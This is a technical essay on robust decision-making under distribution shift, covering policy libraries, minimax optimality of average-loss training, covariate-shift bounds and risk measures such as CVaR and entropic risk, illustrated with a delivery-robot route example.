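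The reward floor V also limits how often the robot may use route B. If the deployed task pays as in the first source task and V lies between 6 and 7, the robot may spend at most a fraction 7 − V of its trips on B. The regret of the risk-neutral library then falls to 2L(7 − V), because the library is compared only with policies that meet the floor. A library that contained only B would have no acceptable policy above a floor of 6. A cautious developer who trained only on the first task would have such a library, but the theorem excludes this case by assuming that every hull meets the floor.

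The worst-case risk ρ̂ is defined as a distance from a favoured behaviour, which is unusual for a real hazard, but in the example it is equivalent to an ordinary hazard on route A. It equals 2L times the share of trips on A. In general, the same worst-case regret arises from hazard maps that assign each state and action a cost between 0 and 2L. Suppose one player chooses the map and the other chooses a mixture from H. The first tries to maximise the mixture's extra cost over d̂, and the second tries to minimise it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of this game is the same whoever moves first. If the mixture is chosen first, the best reply is to put the highest cost wherever the mixture spends more time than d̂ and no cost elsewhere, which yields L times the distance between them. The value of the game is therefore Lδ.

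The breadth of the set of risks affects the verdict more than L does. Suppose a city has 100 separate routes and a library contains 99 of them. The library's δ is still 2, the same as for a library with a single route, because a map could put a hazard on all 99 and leave the missing route clear. But if hazards can affect only one route at a time, a library with any two acceptable routes has zero regret. A developer who knows roughly how widespread a hazard could be therefore needs far less variety than the worst-case calculation implies.

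### Source tasks that reach every corner

The hull assumption does hold if the risk-neutral library contains every corner of D. Its hull is then D itself, and regret is zero for every risk. In principle, a suitable choice of source tasks can achieve this. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, show that every corner of the set of achievable occupancies is optimal for some reward. Since expected reward is linear in occupancy, a reward corresponds to a direction, and the policies that maximise it are those that lie farthest in that direction. Every corner sticks out farthest in some direction. (Eysenbach and colleagues record only the share of time in each state, but they note that adding the previous action to the description of the state extends the analysis to rewards for actions.)

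Doing so can require an enormous number of policies, because with |𝒜| actions and |𝒮| states there can be up to |𝒜|^|𝒮| corners. For a map of 25 squares with four possible moves on each, that limit is 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵. The actual number may be much smaller, because some deterministic policies share an occupancy or do not lie at corners. By comparison, the navigation library in the later TRAM experiment had 39 policies.

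Shorter lists of training tasks can leave some rewards without an optimal policy. Suppose we train a separate policy for each combination of state and action, with a reward only for that combination. Eysenbach and colleagues construct a world with three states and two actions in which none of these policies is optimal when the reward is for being in either of two particular states. If no policy in a library is optimal for a reward, no mixture of them is either.

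Automatic methods for finding varied policies can also miss corners. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a popular approach that trains without any reward and instead maximises the mutual information between a policy's label and the states it visits. It looks for policies that an observer could tell apart by where the robot goes. Every policy it selects lies at a corner, so each is optimal for some reward. But under a mild regularity condition, it selects at most |𝒮| distinct policies. That would be 25 on the small map, and in one example with three states it selects only two. The number is limited because all the selected policies must be equally far, by KL divergence, from their own average, and each new policy adds another equation for that average to satisfy. The count does not determine δ, since the missing corners might lie close to the hull, but a developer can't assume that they do.

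Very rich source tasks weaken the theorem as an argument for risk-neutral training. Suppose the cautious developer adds a copy of the first task with one-tenth the rewards. Route A then has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.81, so with a penalty of 0.1 it scores 0.619 against 0.6 for B, and the robot learns A. Multiplying rewards by t multiplies the mean by t and the variance by t². If one deterministic policy has a higher expected reward than all other policies, it therefore also scores highest among deterministic policies under a variance penalty once the rewards are small enough. With scaled-down copies of enough tasks, the cautious library would cover every corner too, and the two libraries would tie. This does not work for CVaR, which shrinks in proportion to the rewards.

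### The best mixture and the policy that the robot follows

The theorem defines regret for the least risky mixture in the hull, and Chehade and colleagues state in the revision that the result does not apply to their scoring rule. In the junction example, the library had zero regret, provided one of the stored policies met the reward floor, yet the scoring rule led the robot into the forbidden zone.

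An operator who wanted the guarantee would have to find the best mixture directly, by choosing weights w₁, …, wₙ to minimise ρ(Σ wⱼdⱼ) subject to the reward floor. When ρ is convex, this is a convex optimisation problem with one unknown per policy, which is usually easy to solve. It is harder for some other risks, including the per-step variance, which Chehade and colleagues note is generally concave in occupancy.

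The robot could then pick one policy at random before each journey. Alternatively, Eysenbach and colleagues describe a single policy with exactly the same occupancy as the mixture. In state s it follows source policy j with probability

wⱼ dⱼ(s) / Σₖ wₖ dₖ(s),

where dⱼ(s) is the share of time that policy j spends in that state. At the junction, policy 2 has dⱼ(s) = 0 because it never goes there. The robot would therefore continue to follow policy 1 and turn left, as policy 1 did when the developer measured its risk. This method needs occupancies detailed enough to cover every state, which a large environment may not allow. It also gives up any gain from leaving the hull, such as TRAM made in one set of navigation tests.

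### Choosing tasks for the worst reward

If a hazard adds a cost to certain states and actions, it is equivalent to a negative reward. Work on preparing for unknown rewards therefore bears directly on the question of which policies to store. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, assume that tasks differ only in their rewards, that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system sees the weights at deployment. The system then uses whichever stored policy earns the most. Their aim is to find the set of policies that solves

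max over sets Π of ( min over w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of ( max over π in Π of w · ψ(π) ) ),

where w is the list of weights, ‖w‖₂ is its ordinary Euclidean length, and ψ(π) is the list of successor features of policy π, multiplied by 1 − γ.

Their algorithm builds the set one policy at a time, starting with the best policy for a random reward. In each round it finds the reward on which the current set does worst, trains a new policy to maximise that reward, and adds the policy to the set. It stops when the new policy does no better on that reward than the policies already in the set. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case value rises strictly in every round, and that when the algorithm stops, adding any single policy would not raise that value.

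When the algorithm stops, there is a reward w̄ on which no policy beats the current set. Any other set, however large, is also evaluated on w̄, so its worst case cannot be better. If training finds the true optimum in each round, the final set is therefore the best possible for this criterion.

But the criterion is a poor guide to how useful a library is, because a reward under which every policy does badly can determine it. Suppose there are three routes with one feature each. A library with only A has a worst-case value of −1, when the reward puts its full negative weight on A. Adding B raises the worst-case value to about −0.71, and including all three routes raises it to about −0.58. A single policy that picks one of the three routes uniformly at random also guarantees −0.58. Yet if the actual reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others, the three-route library earns 1 and the random policy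 only one-third.

This result holds beyond the three-route example. By the minimax theorem, the best worst-case value that any set of policies can achieve equals that of the best single policy, which may be randomized. Zahavy and colleagues describe that policy as the one whose vector of successor features has the smallest norm. A library therefore has no advantage in worst-case value, and the reason to keep one must come from its regret or average performance.

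Experiments by Zahavy and colleagues provide some evidence about average performance. On a 10-by-10 grid with several types of item to collect or avoid, they compared their method with two simpler ones, drawing training rewards at random and rewarding one feature at a time, and measured the average value over 500 random test rewards. Their method needed two policies to reach a value of 0.07, while the alternatives needed four. To reach 0.1, it needed four policies and the alternatives needed seven and nine. They had not designed the algorithm for average performance and describe the result as a bit surprising. Choosing each new task to expose a weakness in the current library therefore looks like an efficient way to gain variety, at least when the features are known and few. A new forbidden zone would fall within this setting only if the features could describe its location.

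### Preparing to adapt

The setting changes again if the system can continue to learn after the reward is known. Eysenbach and colleagues look for the best starting point in that case. Let d₀ be the occupancy of the initial policy, and suppose that moving to another occupancy d costs KL(d ‖ d₀). For a reward r, the total cost is

cost(d₀, r) = min over d in D of ( max over d⁺ in D of r · d⁺ − r · d + KL(d ‖ d₀) ).

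The first two terms are the regret remaining after adaptation. The theorem states that the lowest possible worst-case cost over all rewards equals the largest mutual information the skill-discovery method can achieve. The best starting point is the average occupancy of the policies the method selects.

The proof again relies on the achievable occupancy farthest from d₀. Whatever the reward, the system can move to the best policy d⁺, which leaves no regret and a KL penalty of KL(d⁺ ‖ d₀). The worst-case sum of regret and KL penalty is thus at most the largest KL divergence from d₀ to any achievable occupancy. An adversary can force the sum to reach this bound by choosing the farthest d⁺ and setting the reward in each state to log(d⁺(s)/d₀(s)). Eysenbach and colleagues show that the system's best response is proportional to d₀(s) · exp(r(s)), which for this reward is d⁺ itself. (Their calculation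 ignores the restriction to achievable occupancies, but the argument above about moving to d⁺ fills that gap.) The last step is to choose d₀ so that the farthest occupancy is as near as possible, and a classical result in information theory shows that the average of the selected policies does this.

For a robot with two routes, A and B, treated as two places, the best starting policy is to take each route half the time, which gives a worst-case loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the robot starts by always taking A, its worst-case loss is unbounded, because any switch to B has infinite KL divergence from the starting policy and the reward for B could be arbitrarily large.

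Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this model of learning is idealised. It lets the system adjust its occupancy directly, without collecting data or working out which parameters to change. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how quickly a real robot would adapt, and nothing about a frozen library. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer risk-neutral training to risk-averse training, since skill discovery uses no reward. A developer who wants variety can train for it directly instead of relying on risk-neutral training to produce it.

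## When minimising average loss is already minimax optimal

A developer with a library can wait for the hazard and then choose a policy, but one who must deploy a single predictor, without being told how the data will change, has to make every choice during training. For several prediction problems, researchers have proved that ERM, which minimises average training loss, already does about as well in the worst case as any method could. In those problems, the developer may gain little by training against a worst case instead. The proofs rely on more than the set inclusion behind the library theorem. They also differ in what an imagined adversary can choose, which determines how far a developer can rely on them.

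### Least favourable odds

In the hazard table, routes A, B and C have mean returns of 7, 6 and 5 without the hazard, which lies on one of them and lowers its return by 12. Suppose an adversary places the hazard at random, with probability 5/12 on A, 1/3 on B and 1/4 on C. Route A then averages 7 − 5 = 2, route B 6 − 4 = 2, and route C 5 − 3 = 2, so every mixture of the routes also averages 2. No policy can therefore guarantee an expected return above 2, because the guarantee would also have to hold when the hazard is placed this way.

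The robot can reach this limit by picking one of the three routes uniformly at random. If the hazard is on A, its expected return is (−5 + 6 + 5)/3 = 2, and the other two rows of the table also give 2. The equal mix is therefore minimax. Always taking A, the best choice when the robot had to commit to one route, is much worse because it can return −5.

Statisticians call such odds a least favourable distribution, because they make the best achievable expected return as low as possible. Abraham Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice on average against a least favourable distribution. In the robot's case, the equal mix earns at least 2 wherever the hazard lies, so it averages at least 2 against these odds, and no policy averages more. A developer who averages over a least favourable distribution can therefore find a minimax policy by maximising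 expected performance.

But a best response to the least favourable odds need not be minimax. Always taking A also averages 2 against them, so an expected-reward objective does not favour the equal mix over route A. If the developer slightly underestimates the probability that the hazard is on A, route A has a strictly higher average under the estimated odds. A best response is minimax if its expected return at every hazard location is at least its average against the least favourable odds. The equal mix meets this condition, but route A does not. A best response is also minimax if it is unique and a minimax policy exists. Training against the least favourable odds is therefore safer in prediction problems with a strictly convex loss, where ties are rarer than in a choice between routes.

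The guarantee of 2 is also only an average over the robot's random choice. One trip in three still goes through the hazard, so the equal mix will not reassure someone who cares about the worst trips.

Statisticians often use only half of Wald's argument. A method's worst-case loss is never smaller than its average loss over a prior, so the lowest average loss achievable under any given prior is a lower bound on every method's worst-case loss. If ERM's worst-case loss is close to that bound, no other method can have a much lower one.

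### Matching bounds under covariate shift

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for covariate shift, a common kind of change in the data. The distribution of the inputs x changes between training and deployment, but the distribution of the output y given x stays the same. For example, a model that predicts braking distance from speed and road surface may be trained mostly on data from dry roads and then used mostly on wet ones. This is covariate shift as long as a wet road has the same effect on braking in both periods.

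Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters under which the observed outputs are most probable. It is ERM with the loss −log f(y | x; β), where f is the model's conditional probability and β its parameters. If the outputs have Gaussian noise of fixed variance, it is equivalent to least squares. The model is well specified if some parameter value β* gives the true distribution of y for every x.

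Ge and colleagues measure the excess risk, which is the expected loss on the deployment data minus the loss of β* on the same data. They prove that, with enough training examples, maximum likelihood satisfies

excess risk ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here n is the number of examples, d the number of parameters and c a constant. The matrices I_S and I_T are the Fisher information on the training and deployment inputs, which measures how sharply the expected loss curves around β*. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In outline, the proof goes as follows.

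1. Near β*, the average training loss is close to a quadratic bowl with curvature I_S. Noise in the sample moves the bottom of the bowl, so the error in the estimated parameters has a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n.
2. Because the model is well specified, β* also minimises the expected loss on the deployment inputs. A small parameter error e therefore costs about ½ eᵀI_T e there.
3. Averaging this cost over the noise gives about ½ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. The remaining terms are smaller once n passes a threshold.

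To prove the lower bound, Ge and colleagues place a prior on a small cube of possible true parameters. They then bound the average excess risk under this prior using a Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits how precisely any method can estimate parameters from n examples. So for every method, even one designed with full knowledge of both input distributions, some true parameters give an expected excess risk of at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n).

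The two bounds match because both depend on the same trace divided by n. Ge and colleagues say they match up to a constant factor, but their general upper bound also contains log(d/δ), so the theorems as stated leave a logarithmic gap.

The adversary in this theorem chooses the true parameters but not the deployment inputs. The result is still useful to a developer who doesn't know the deployment inputs, because maximum likelihood fits the model without using them. The same fitted model is therefore close to optimal for every deployment distribution that satisfies the assumptions, and the developer does not have to guess which one will occur.

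Minimising average loss can be minimax optimal and still leave a large error. In a linear regression example from Ge and colleagues, the training inputs have mean zero and unit variance, and the deployment inputs have mean α and variance σ². The trace is then ‖α‖² + σ²d. With ten inputs (d = 10) and σ = 1, a shift of length 100 raises the trace from 10 to 10,010, so the error bound grows about a thousandfold. No other use of the same data would avoid most of this loss, according to the theorem.

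The amount of data needed can also be very large. For logistic regression with a shift of length r, the threshold is of order d⁴(1 + r⁶), or about ten billion examples when d and r are both 10. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their general method may overstate this number.

Covariate shift also excludes many of the deployment risks that concern Chehade and colleagues. For example, a new forbidden zone changes the right action at a location the robot already knew. The theorem covers unfamiliar inputs only when the right action for each input stays the same, so cases like this need a different argument.

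### When the model class does not contain the truth

Step 2 of the upper bound fails if the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter value gives the true relation. Suppose that x is always 1 or 2, the true relation is y = x², and the model can only fit a line through the origin, y = bx. In training, 90% of the inputs are 1. At deployment, 90% are 2. As the number of training examples grows, least squares approaches b ≈ 1.31, which has a mean squared error of about 1.73 at deployment. With b ≈ 1.97, the error would be about 0.10. If the true relation had been y = 2x plus noise, least squares would have approached b = 2 on either distribution, so the harm from the shift would have vanished as the training data grew.

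A standard remedy is to weight the loss on each training example by the ratio of its probability at deployment to its probability in training. In the example, the weights are 1/9 for x = 1 and 9 for x = 2, and the weighted fit approaches the best line for deployment. Ge and colleagues prove that weighted maximum likelihood can converge to the best deployment parameters where unweighted maximum likelihood does not. They also bound the weighted estimator's excess risk when the ratio never exceeds a fixed limit.

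This remedy requires the deployment distribution in advance, which the developer does not know. It also makes the fit depend heavily on a few examples with large weights. When the model is well specified, the weighted bound is never smaller than the plain one, so the correction only adds noise. The evidence that weighting is optimal under misspecification is also weaker, because the matching lower bound holds only for specially constructed distributions and model classes.

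Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. This is plausible, but the theorem also requires enough examples to determine all the parameters and, in its general form, a training loss with a single minimum. Large neural networks usually violate the single-minimum condition, since exchanging two hidden units gives different parameters with the same predictions. Ge and colleagues do extend the result to one problem with a symmetry, in which β and −β fit equally well. Still, the theorem's other assumptions are hardest to defend for the models that are most likely to be well specified.

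### More parameters than the data can determine

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, extend the analysis to linear models that may have more parameters than training examples. They assume the true parameters lie in a known ellipsoid and compute the lower bound by searching for the least favourable prior on that set. The best method takes the best estimator for the training distribution and applies a linear transformation that depends on the deployment inputs.

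A simple case shows why. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated, that input i has variance sᵢ in training and tᵢ at deployment, and that the true parameters lie in a ball of radius 1. If the method multiplies its estimate of parameter i by aᵢ, then up to constants its worst-case error is

max over i of tᵢ(1 − aᵢ)² + (σ²/n) · Σ tᵢaᵢ²/sᵢ,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is the bias from shrinking the estimates, and it is a maximum because the adversary can put the whole truth into one parameter. The second term is the noise, which adds up over all the parameters. Once some bias is unavoidable in one parameter, the method can set any parameter with a smaller tᵢ to zero without increasing the maximum, and this removes some noise. But the developer has to know the tᵢ to choose which parameters to drop.

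So in high dimensions, not knowing the shift can noticeably increase the loss. Liu and colleagues find large families of shifts for which the increase is at most a logarithmic factor. They study stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which updates the parameters one example at a time and uses no deployment inputs. The training variances fall as i^(−a), and s measures how strongly the truth is concentrated in the high-variance inputs. With suitable step sizes, plain gradient descent is optimal up to logarithmic factors when s ≥ 1 − 1/a. Adding momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, extends the range to s > (a − 1)²/(a(2a − 1)). For a = 2, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 1/6.

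Even an optimal procedure can perform poorly in deployment long after its error on the training distribution starts to fall. In one example, good deployment performance requires accurate estimates of the first d₀ parameters. The deployment error stays roughly flat until the number of examples reaches the order of d₀^(a+1), or about 1,000 for d₀ = 10 and a = 2, and then falls quickly. The training-distribution error declines steadily throughout, so a developer who watches only average loss on that distribution would not notice the problem.

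Another extension, *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm For Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2025), studies how to estimate averages over the deployment distribution. It adds a correction stage to an already optimal predictor and proves that the combination is optimal when the training and deployment distributions are known. For unknown distributions, it gives a truncated version and an upper bound on its error, but does not claim that this version is optimal.

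### Training on a uniform distribution

The covariate-shift theorems fix the training distribution and look for the best way to use it. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, ask which training distribution the developer should want. Their adversary can choose any deployment distribution q on a known domain of inputs, provided that q is sufficiently spread out:

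H(q) ≥ H(u) − γ.

Here H is entropy, a measure of spread, and u is the uniform distribution, which has the highest entropy on the domain. A distribution that is uniform over half the domain has entropy lower than that of u by log 2, or about 0.69. As γ grows, the adversary can concentrate on smaller regions where the model is wrong.

Loukas and colleagues prove that uniform training gives the lowest worst-case error for classifiers that are either right or wrong on each input. The theorem assumes that the developer can reach the same error rate ε, below one half, whatever the training distribution. The worst case also includes the least favourable outcome of training, since the learner might return any classifier with that error rate.

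1. Let v be the share of the domain on which the classifier is wrong. To give that region probability α while staying as spread out as possible, the adversary makes q uniform inside the region and uniform outside it.
2. The entropy shortfall is then α log(α/v) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − v)). The worst-case error is the largest α that keeps this at or below γ, and it increases with v until it reaches 1.
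3. Under uniform training, v equals ε. Under any other training distribution, all the errors might lie where training examples were rarest. A region with probability ε can then take up more than ε of the domain, and the worst such region never takes up less.

The developer doesn't need to know γ to apply this result, but the guarantee depends heavily on it. If the error rate under uniform training is 1%, the formula in step 2 gives a worst-case error of about 36% for γ = 1 and about 8% for γ = 0.1.

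The guarantee is vacuous unless ε is below e^(−γ). Suppose there are 20 features and deployment uses only half the range of each. The deployment distribution then covers about one-millionth of the domain, so the uniform error rate would have to be below about one in a million to rule out a model that is always wrong there. Loukas and colleagues therefore conclude that the deployment distribution must be very diverse for this robustness to be possible.

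The assumption of equal error rates is the weakest part of the argument. A uniform sample contains many unusual inputs, so a developer with a fixed budget may get error down to 1% on ordinary data but only to 10% on uniform data. Loukas and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not account for inductive bias, meaning a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions, or the effects of a finite sample. A developer who has examples from deployment also has less reason to train for every diverse distribution.

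The theorem therefore supports minimising average loss over a uniform distribution, which may be quite different from minimising it over the data at hand. A developer without uniform data can weight each example in proportion to 1/p(x), where p is the density of the training data. Loukas and colleagues show that very large weights make the result less reliable on a finite sample, and suggest capping them.

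They also give a bound for light fine-tuning, which changes an existing model only a little. The worst-case error is at most the training error plus twice the distance between the distributions of models before and after fine-tuning. However, the proof assumes that the initial model gives every label the same probability on every input, so with k labels its error rate is 1 − 1/k. Moving a distance D from it can lower the training error by at most D/2, while the bound adds 2D, so the bound can never guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

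### A repeated game against an adversary

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) state in the abstract of *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that empirical risk minimisation (ERM), "or a noisy variant", is minimax optimal for generalising to new environments. An environment is a distribution of examples, such as the images from one hospital. The claim is about regret over many rounds, and it does not hold in general for worst-case loss in a single deployment.

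In each round t, the learner chooses parameters βₜ, and the adversary then presents an environment with expected loss fₜ. The learner sees that environment before choosing again. After T rounds, the regret is

R_T = Σ fₜ(βₜ) − min over β of Σ fₜ(β).

This compares the learner with the best single predictor for the whole sequence, a more lenient standard than the best response to each environment separately. ERM chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss on all environments so far.

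For interpolation, the adversary may present any mixture of a fixed list of environments. If the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), existing results show that the regret of ERM grows no faster than log T. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a slower rate unless a single predictor is best for every environment. In their proof, the adversary can always add regret of order 1/t in round t, which sums to about log T. Restricting the adversary to mixtures therefore hardly weakens it, even if the learner knows the list.

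An example shows the difference between this result and a one-round guarantee. Suppose the right prediction is 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2, and the loss is squared error. After seeing environment 1 nine times and environment 2 once, ERM predicts 0.1. If environment 2 comes next, ERM's loss is 0.81, while the minimax prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. But if environment 2 keeps appearing, ERM's prediction moves towards 1, while the minimax prediction's loss stays at 0.25 per round. ERM's total loss over these later rounds is lower from the 25th onwards.

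Rosenfeld and colleagues present their game as a supplement to the one-round analysis, which they consider appropriate when even a tiny mistake is fatal. Their result is useful to a developer who can survive early errors and retrain on what the system encounters, but not to one who must freeze the model, because ERM's advantage comes entirely from feedback.

For extrapolation, the adversary may also use slightly negative weights, such as 1.2 times the loss in environment 1 minus 0.2 times the loss in environment 2. If the adversary can react to the learner's choices, no method can guarantee that the average regret per round goes to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore consider an adversary that fixes the whole sequence in advance. The lowest total regret that any method can guarantee then grows as √T over T rounds. The noisy variant of ERM attains this rate by adding a random linear term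 to the total loss before minimising.

That variant assumes a procedure that can approximately minimise non-convex functions. Without one, achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. It is also unclear how well negative weights describe real shifts. In the example that Rosenfeld and colleagues use against every method, the combined loss becomes negative for large parameters even though neither original loss is ever negative, so no actual distribution of test data could produce it.

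### Shifts that the training data cannot settle

More data helps in all the prediction results so far, if their assumptions hold. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study a case where even unlimited training data leaves the worst-case loss uncertain. They call the worst-case loss partially identifiable when several values are consistent with everything the developer can observe.

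In their linear model, the inputs and output in an environment satisfy

X = A + η and Y = β*ᵀX + ξ.

The shift A varies between environments, while β* and the distribution of the noise terms η and ξ stay fixed. The noise terms may be correlated because a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the output. If they are, the distribution of Y given X can change with A, so this is not covariate shift and the result for maximum likelihood does not apply.

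Suppose that there is one input, that it never shifted in training, and that least squares gives it a coefficient of 0.5. Part of this may be a real effect of X on Y and part may come from the hidden factor. The developer knows only that the real effect β* lies between −1 and 1. If the input shifts at deployment by an amount whose mean square is g, then a predictor with coefficient b incurs an extra loss of g(β* − b)². Taking the worst possible β*, and measuring the input so that its training variance is 1, the total loss is

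g(1 + |b|)² + (b − 0.5)² + a constant.

The best coefficient shrinks from 0.5 as g grows and equals zero once g reaches 0.5, so the predictor then ignores the input. At g = 10, ignoring the input gives a loss of 10.25 plus the constant, compared with 22.5 plus the constant for least squares. Both losses grow with g, but the least-squares loss grows 2.25 times as fast.

The general theorem has the same form. Kostin and colleagues distinguish directions in which the inputs shifted during training from new directions, in which they did not. Along new directions, even the best predictor's worst-case loss grows linearly with the size of the shift, and for large shifts the optimal predictor ignores those directions. Least squares on the pooled data is suboptimal, and so is anchor regression, a robust method that protects against stronger shifts in directions already seen in training. A method that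 protects against familiar shifts can therefore leave a developer almost as exposed to new kinds of shift as plain ERM does.

Kostin and colleagues also tested these methods on single-cell gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three others, training on normal cells and on cells in which one of the three had been disabled. When the test cells had the same gene disabled, anchor regression and a related robust method performed best. When some test cells had a different gene disabled, both did worse than least squares. The predictor designed for partial identifiability then outperformed all three, and its lead grew with the share of these cells.

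Using this predictor still requires a bound on the size of the real effect and some idea of how large the new shifts could be. The proof covers only linear models with squared error, so the gene experiment is encouraging but limited evidence about other settings. The theorem shows that more data from the same environments cannot reveal whether the coefficient of 0.5 reflects a real effect. To find out, the developer would have to observe or cause a shift in that input.

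| Result | What the adversary chooses | Main assumptions | Proof method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An equal mix of routes guarantees an expected return of 2 | The location of one hazard | The robot can randomise after the hazard is fixed | Least favourable distribution |
| Maximum likelihood is optimal up to a logarithmic factor (Ge and colleagues) | The true parameters | Covariate shift, a well-specified model and enough data | Upper bound matched by a lower bound from a prior |
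| A transformed estimator is optimal, and gradient descent nearly so for some shifts (Liu and colleagues) | The true parameters within an ellipsoid | A linear model; known input covariances for the transformation | Matching bounds, with a search over priors |
| Uniform training minimises worst-case error (Loukas and colleagues) | A spread-out deployment distribution and the location of the errors | The same error rate on any training distribution | Entropy argument |
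| ERM has the best regret rate, log T (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | A sequence of mixtures of environments | Strongly convex losses and feedback after every round | Repeated game |
| Noisy ERM has the best regret rate, √T (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | A sequence fixed in advance, with some negative weights | A procedure for non-convex minimisation and feedback after every round | Repeated game |
| Ignoring new shift directions is optimal when the shifts are large (Kostin and colleagues) | The shift and any real effect consistent with the training data | A linear model with bounded effects | Explicit formula for the worst-case loss |

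## Training against a worst case or a bad tail

The results favouring average loss depend on conditions such as a well-specified model or feedback after every round. A developer who cannot count on those conditions and cannot change the system after deployment has to build in protection during training. This can reduce mean return only slightly. When the delivery robot is trained for its worst 10%, it takes route B instead of A, and its mean return falls by only 1.

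Many risk measures equal the lowest expected return over a set of changes to the training distribution. A risk level such as 10% may look as arbitrary as a guess about the hazard, but it determines how large those changes can be. The developer does not have to know which change will occur, because the objective covers every change in the set.

### Tail averages as worst cases

Suppose that outcome i has return gᵢ and probability pᵢ in training, and that an imagined adversary may replace these probabilities with new ones, pᵢ′. For CVaR at level α,

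CVaR(G) = min over p′ of Σ pᵢ′gᵢ, with pᵢ′ ≤ pᵢ/α for every i.

At the 10% level, the adversary may make any outcome up to ten times as likely. The proof is short.

1. List the outcomes from worst to best. If the adversary gives weight to a good outcome while a worse one is still below its cap, moving some weight to the worse one lowers the average.
2. The adversary therefore fills the caps from the bottom of the list until the weights sum to one.
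3. Every outcome below the α-quantile then has weight pᵢ/α, and the outcome at the quantile gets whatever is left. The result is the average of the worst fraction α.

On route A, −20 had a probability of 0.1 in training, so a tenfold increase puts all the weight on it. At the 20% level, the cap is fivefold, so −20 gets half the weight and the score is −5, as before. It takes little caution to prefer route B. At the 75% level, the adversary can raise the accident probability only from 0.1 to 0.133, but this lowers A's mean to 6.

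With entropic risk, the adversary has no cap but pays for every change:

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)] = min over p′ of ( Σ pᵢ′gᵢ + (1/β) KL(p′ ‖ p) ).

To see why, define Z = E[exp(−βG)] and pᵢ* = pᵢ exp(−βgᵢ)/Z. Writing out KL(p′ ‖ p*) and rearranging gives

Σ pᵢ′gᵢ + (1/β) KL(p′ ‖ p) = −(1/β) log Z + (1/β) KL(p′ ‖ p*).

The last term is never negative and is zero when p′ = p*, so the minimum is −(1/β) log Z. For route A at β = 0.1, the adversary raises the accident probability to 0.69. The mean return is then about −10.72, and adding the penalty of 10.04 gives a score of −0.68. At β = 0.01, the penalty for the same change is ten times as large, so the adversary raises the probability only to 0.13.

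*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) also considers entropic value at risk (EVaR), which replaces the penalty on KL divergence with a limit. The adversary may choose any distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution is at most log(1/α).

| Objective | What the adversary may do | Score of route A |
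| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Nothing | 7 |
| CVaR at 20% | Make any outcome up to 5 times as likely | −5 |
| CVaR at 10% | Make any outcome up to 10 times as likely | −20 |
| EVaR at 20% | Change the distribution by a KL divergence of up to log 5 | about −15.9 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | Change the distribution at a price of 10 per unit of KL divergence | about −0.68 |

CVaR and EVaR are coherent risk measures. A coherent measure scales with the stakes, moves one for one with a sure gain, never ranks one policy below another if it does at least as well in every outcome, and never assigns two gambles together more risk than the sum of their separate risks. Ganguly points out in *Geometry-Aware, Adaptive Risk for Agents* that every coherent measure equals a worst-case expectation over some ambiguity set. The variance penalty can't be interpreted this way, because it can rank the windfall route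 below B, and no adversary could give the windfall route a lower mean than B.

### Shifts outside the ambiguity set

If the worst 10% of a policy's training returns average c, its expected return at deployment is at least c under any distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it was in training. CVaR and entropic risk only reweight outcomes seen in training, so neither prepares the robot for an unseen hazard on route B.

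KL sets also exclude new outcomes, because KL divergence becomes infinite when deployment gives any probability to an outcome that had none in training. Ganguly favours Wasserstein sets, which limit how far the adversary can move probability on average. These sets can include new outcomes, but the developer has to decide what to measure the distance between. Suppose distance is measured between returns, and the adversary may lower them by an average of ε. Every route's worst-case mean is then its training mean minus ε, so Route A still comes first, as it does under expected return. A set based on distances across the map could distinguish the routes, but only if the developer can specify how a nearby hazard would affect each one.

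### Average loss plus a sensitivity penalty

The link between small ambiguity sets and a penalty on spread has a precise form. For a decision x and a set of size ε, Gotoh and colleagues write

worst-case expected cost = expected cost + g(ε) · S(x) + smaller terms,

where S(x) is the worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the expected cost rises as the adversary gains room to act. The function g depends on the type of set.

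One type limits the average squared relative change in probability to ε. Write each new probability as p(1 + Δ), so that Δ averages zero and Δ² averages at most ε. The mean return then changes by the covariance of Δ and G, which cannot be lower than −√ε times the standard deviation of G. The worst-case mean equals

E[G] − √ε · sd(G)

as long as the adversary does not need a negative probability to reach it. Route A scores 7 − 9√ε and falls behind B once √ε exceeds 1/9, when the accident probability is again 0.133.

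For the windfall route, the approximation works only until √ε reaches 1/3. Up to that point, the route's score is 8.4 − 7.2√ε. The adversary has then put all the weight on 6, so the true worst case stays at 6 as ε grows, while the penalty formula keeps falling.

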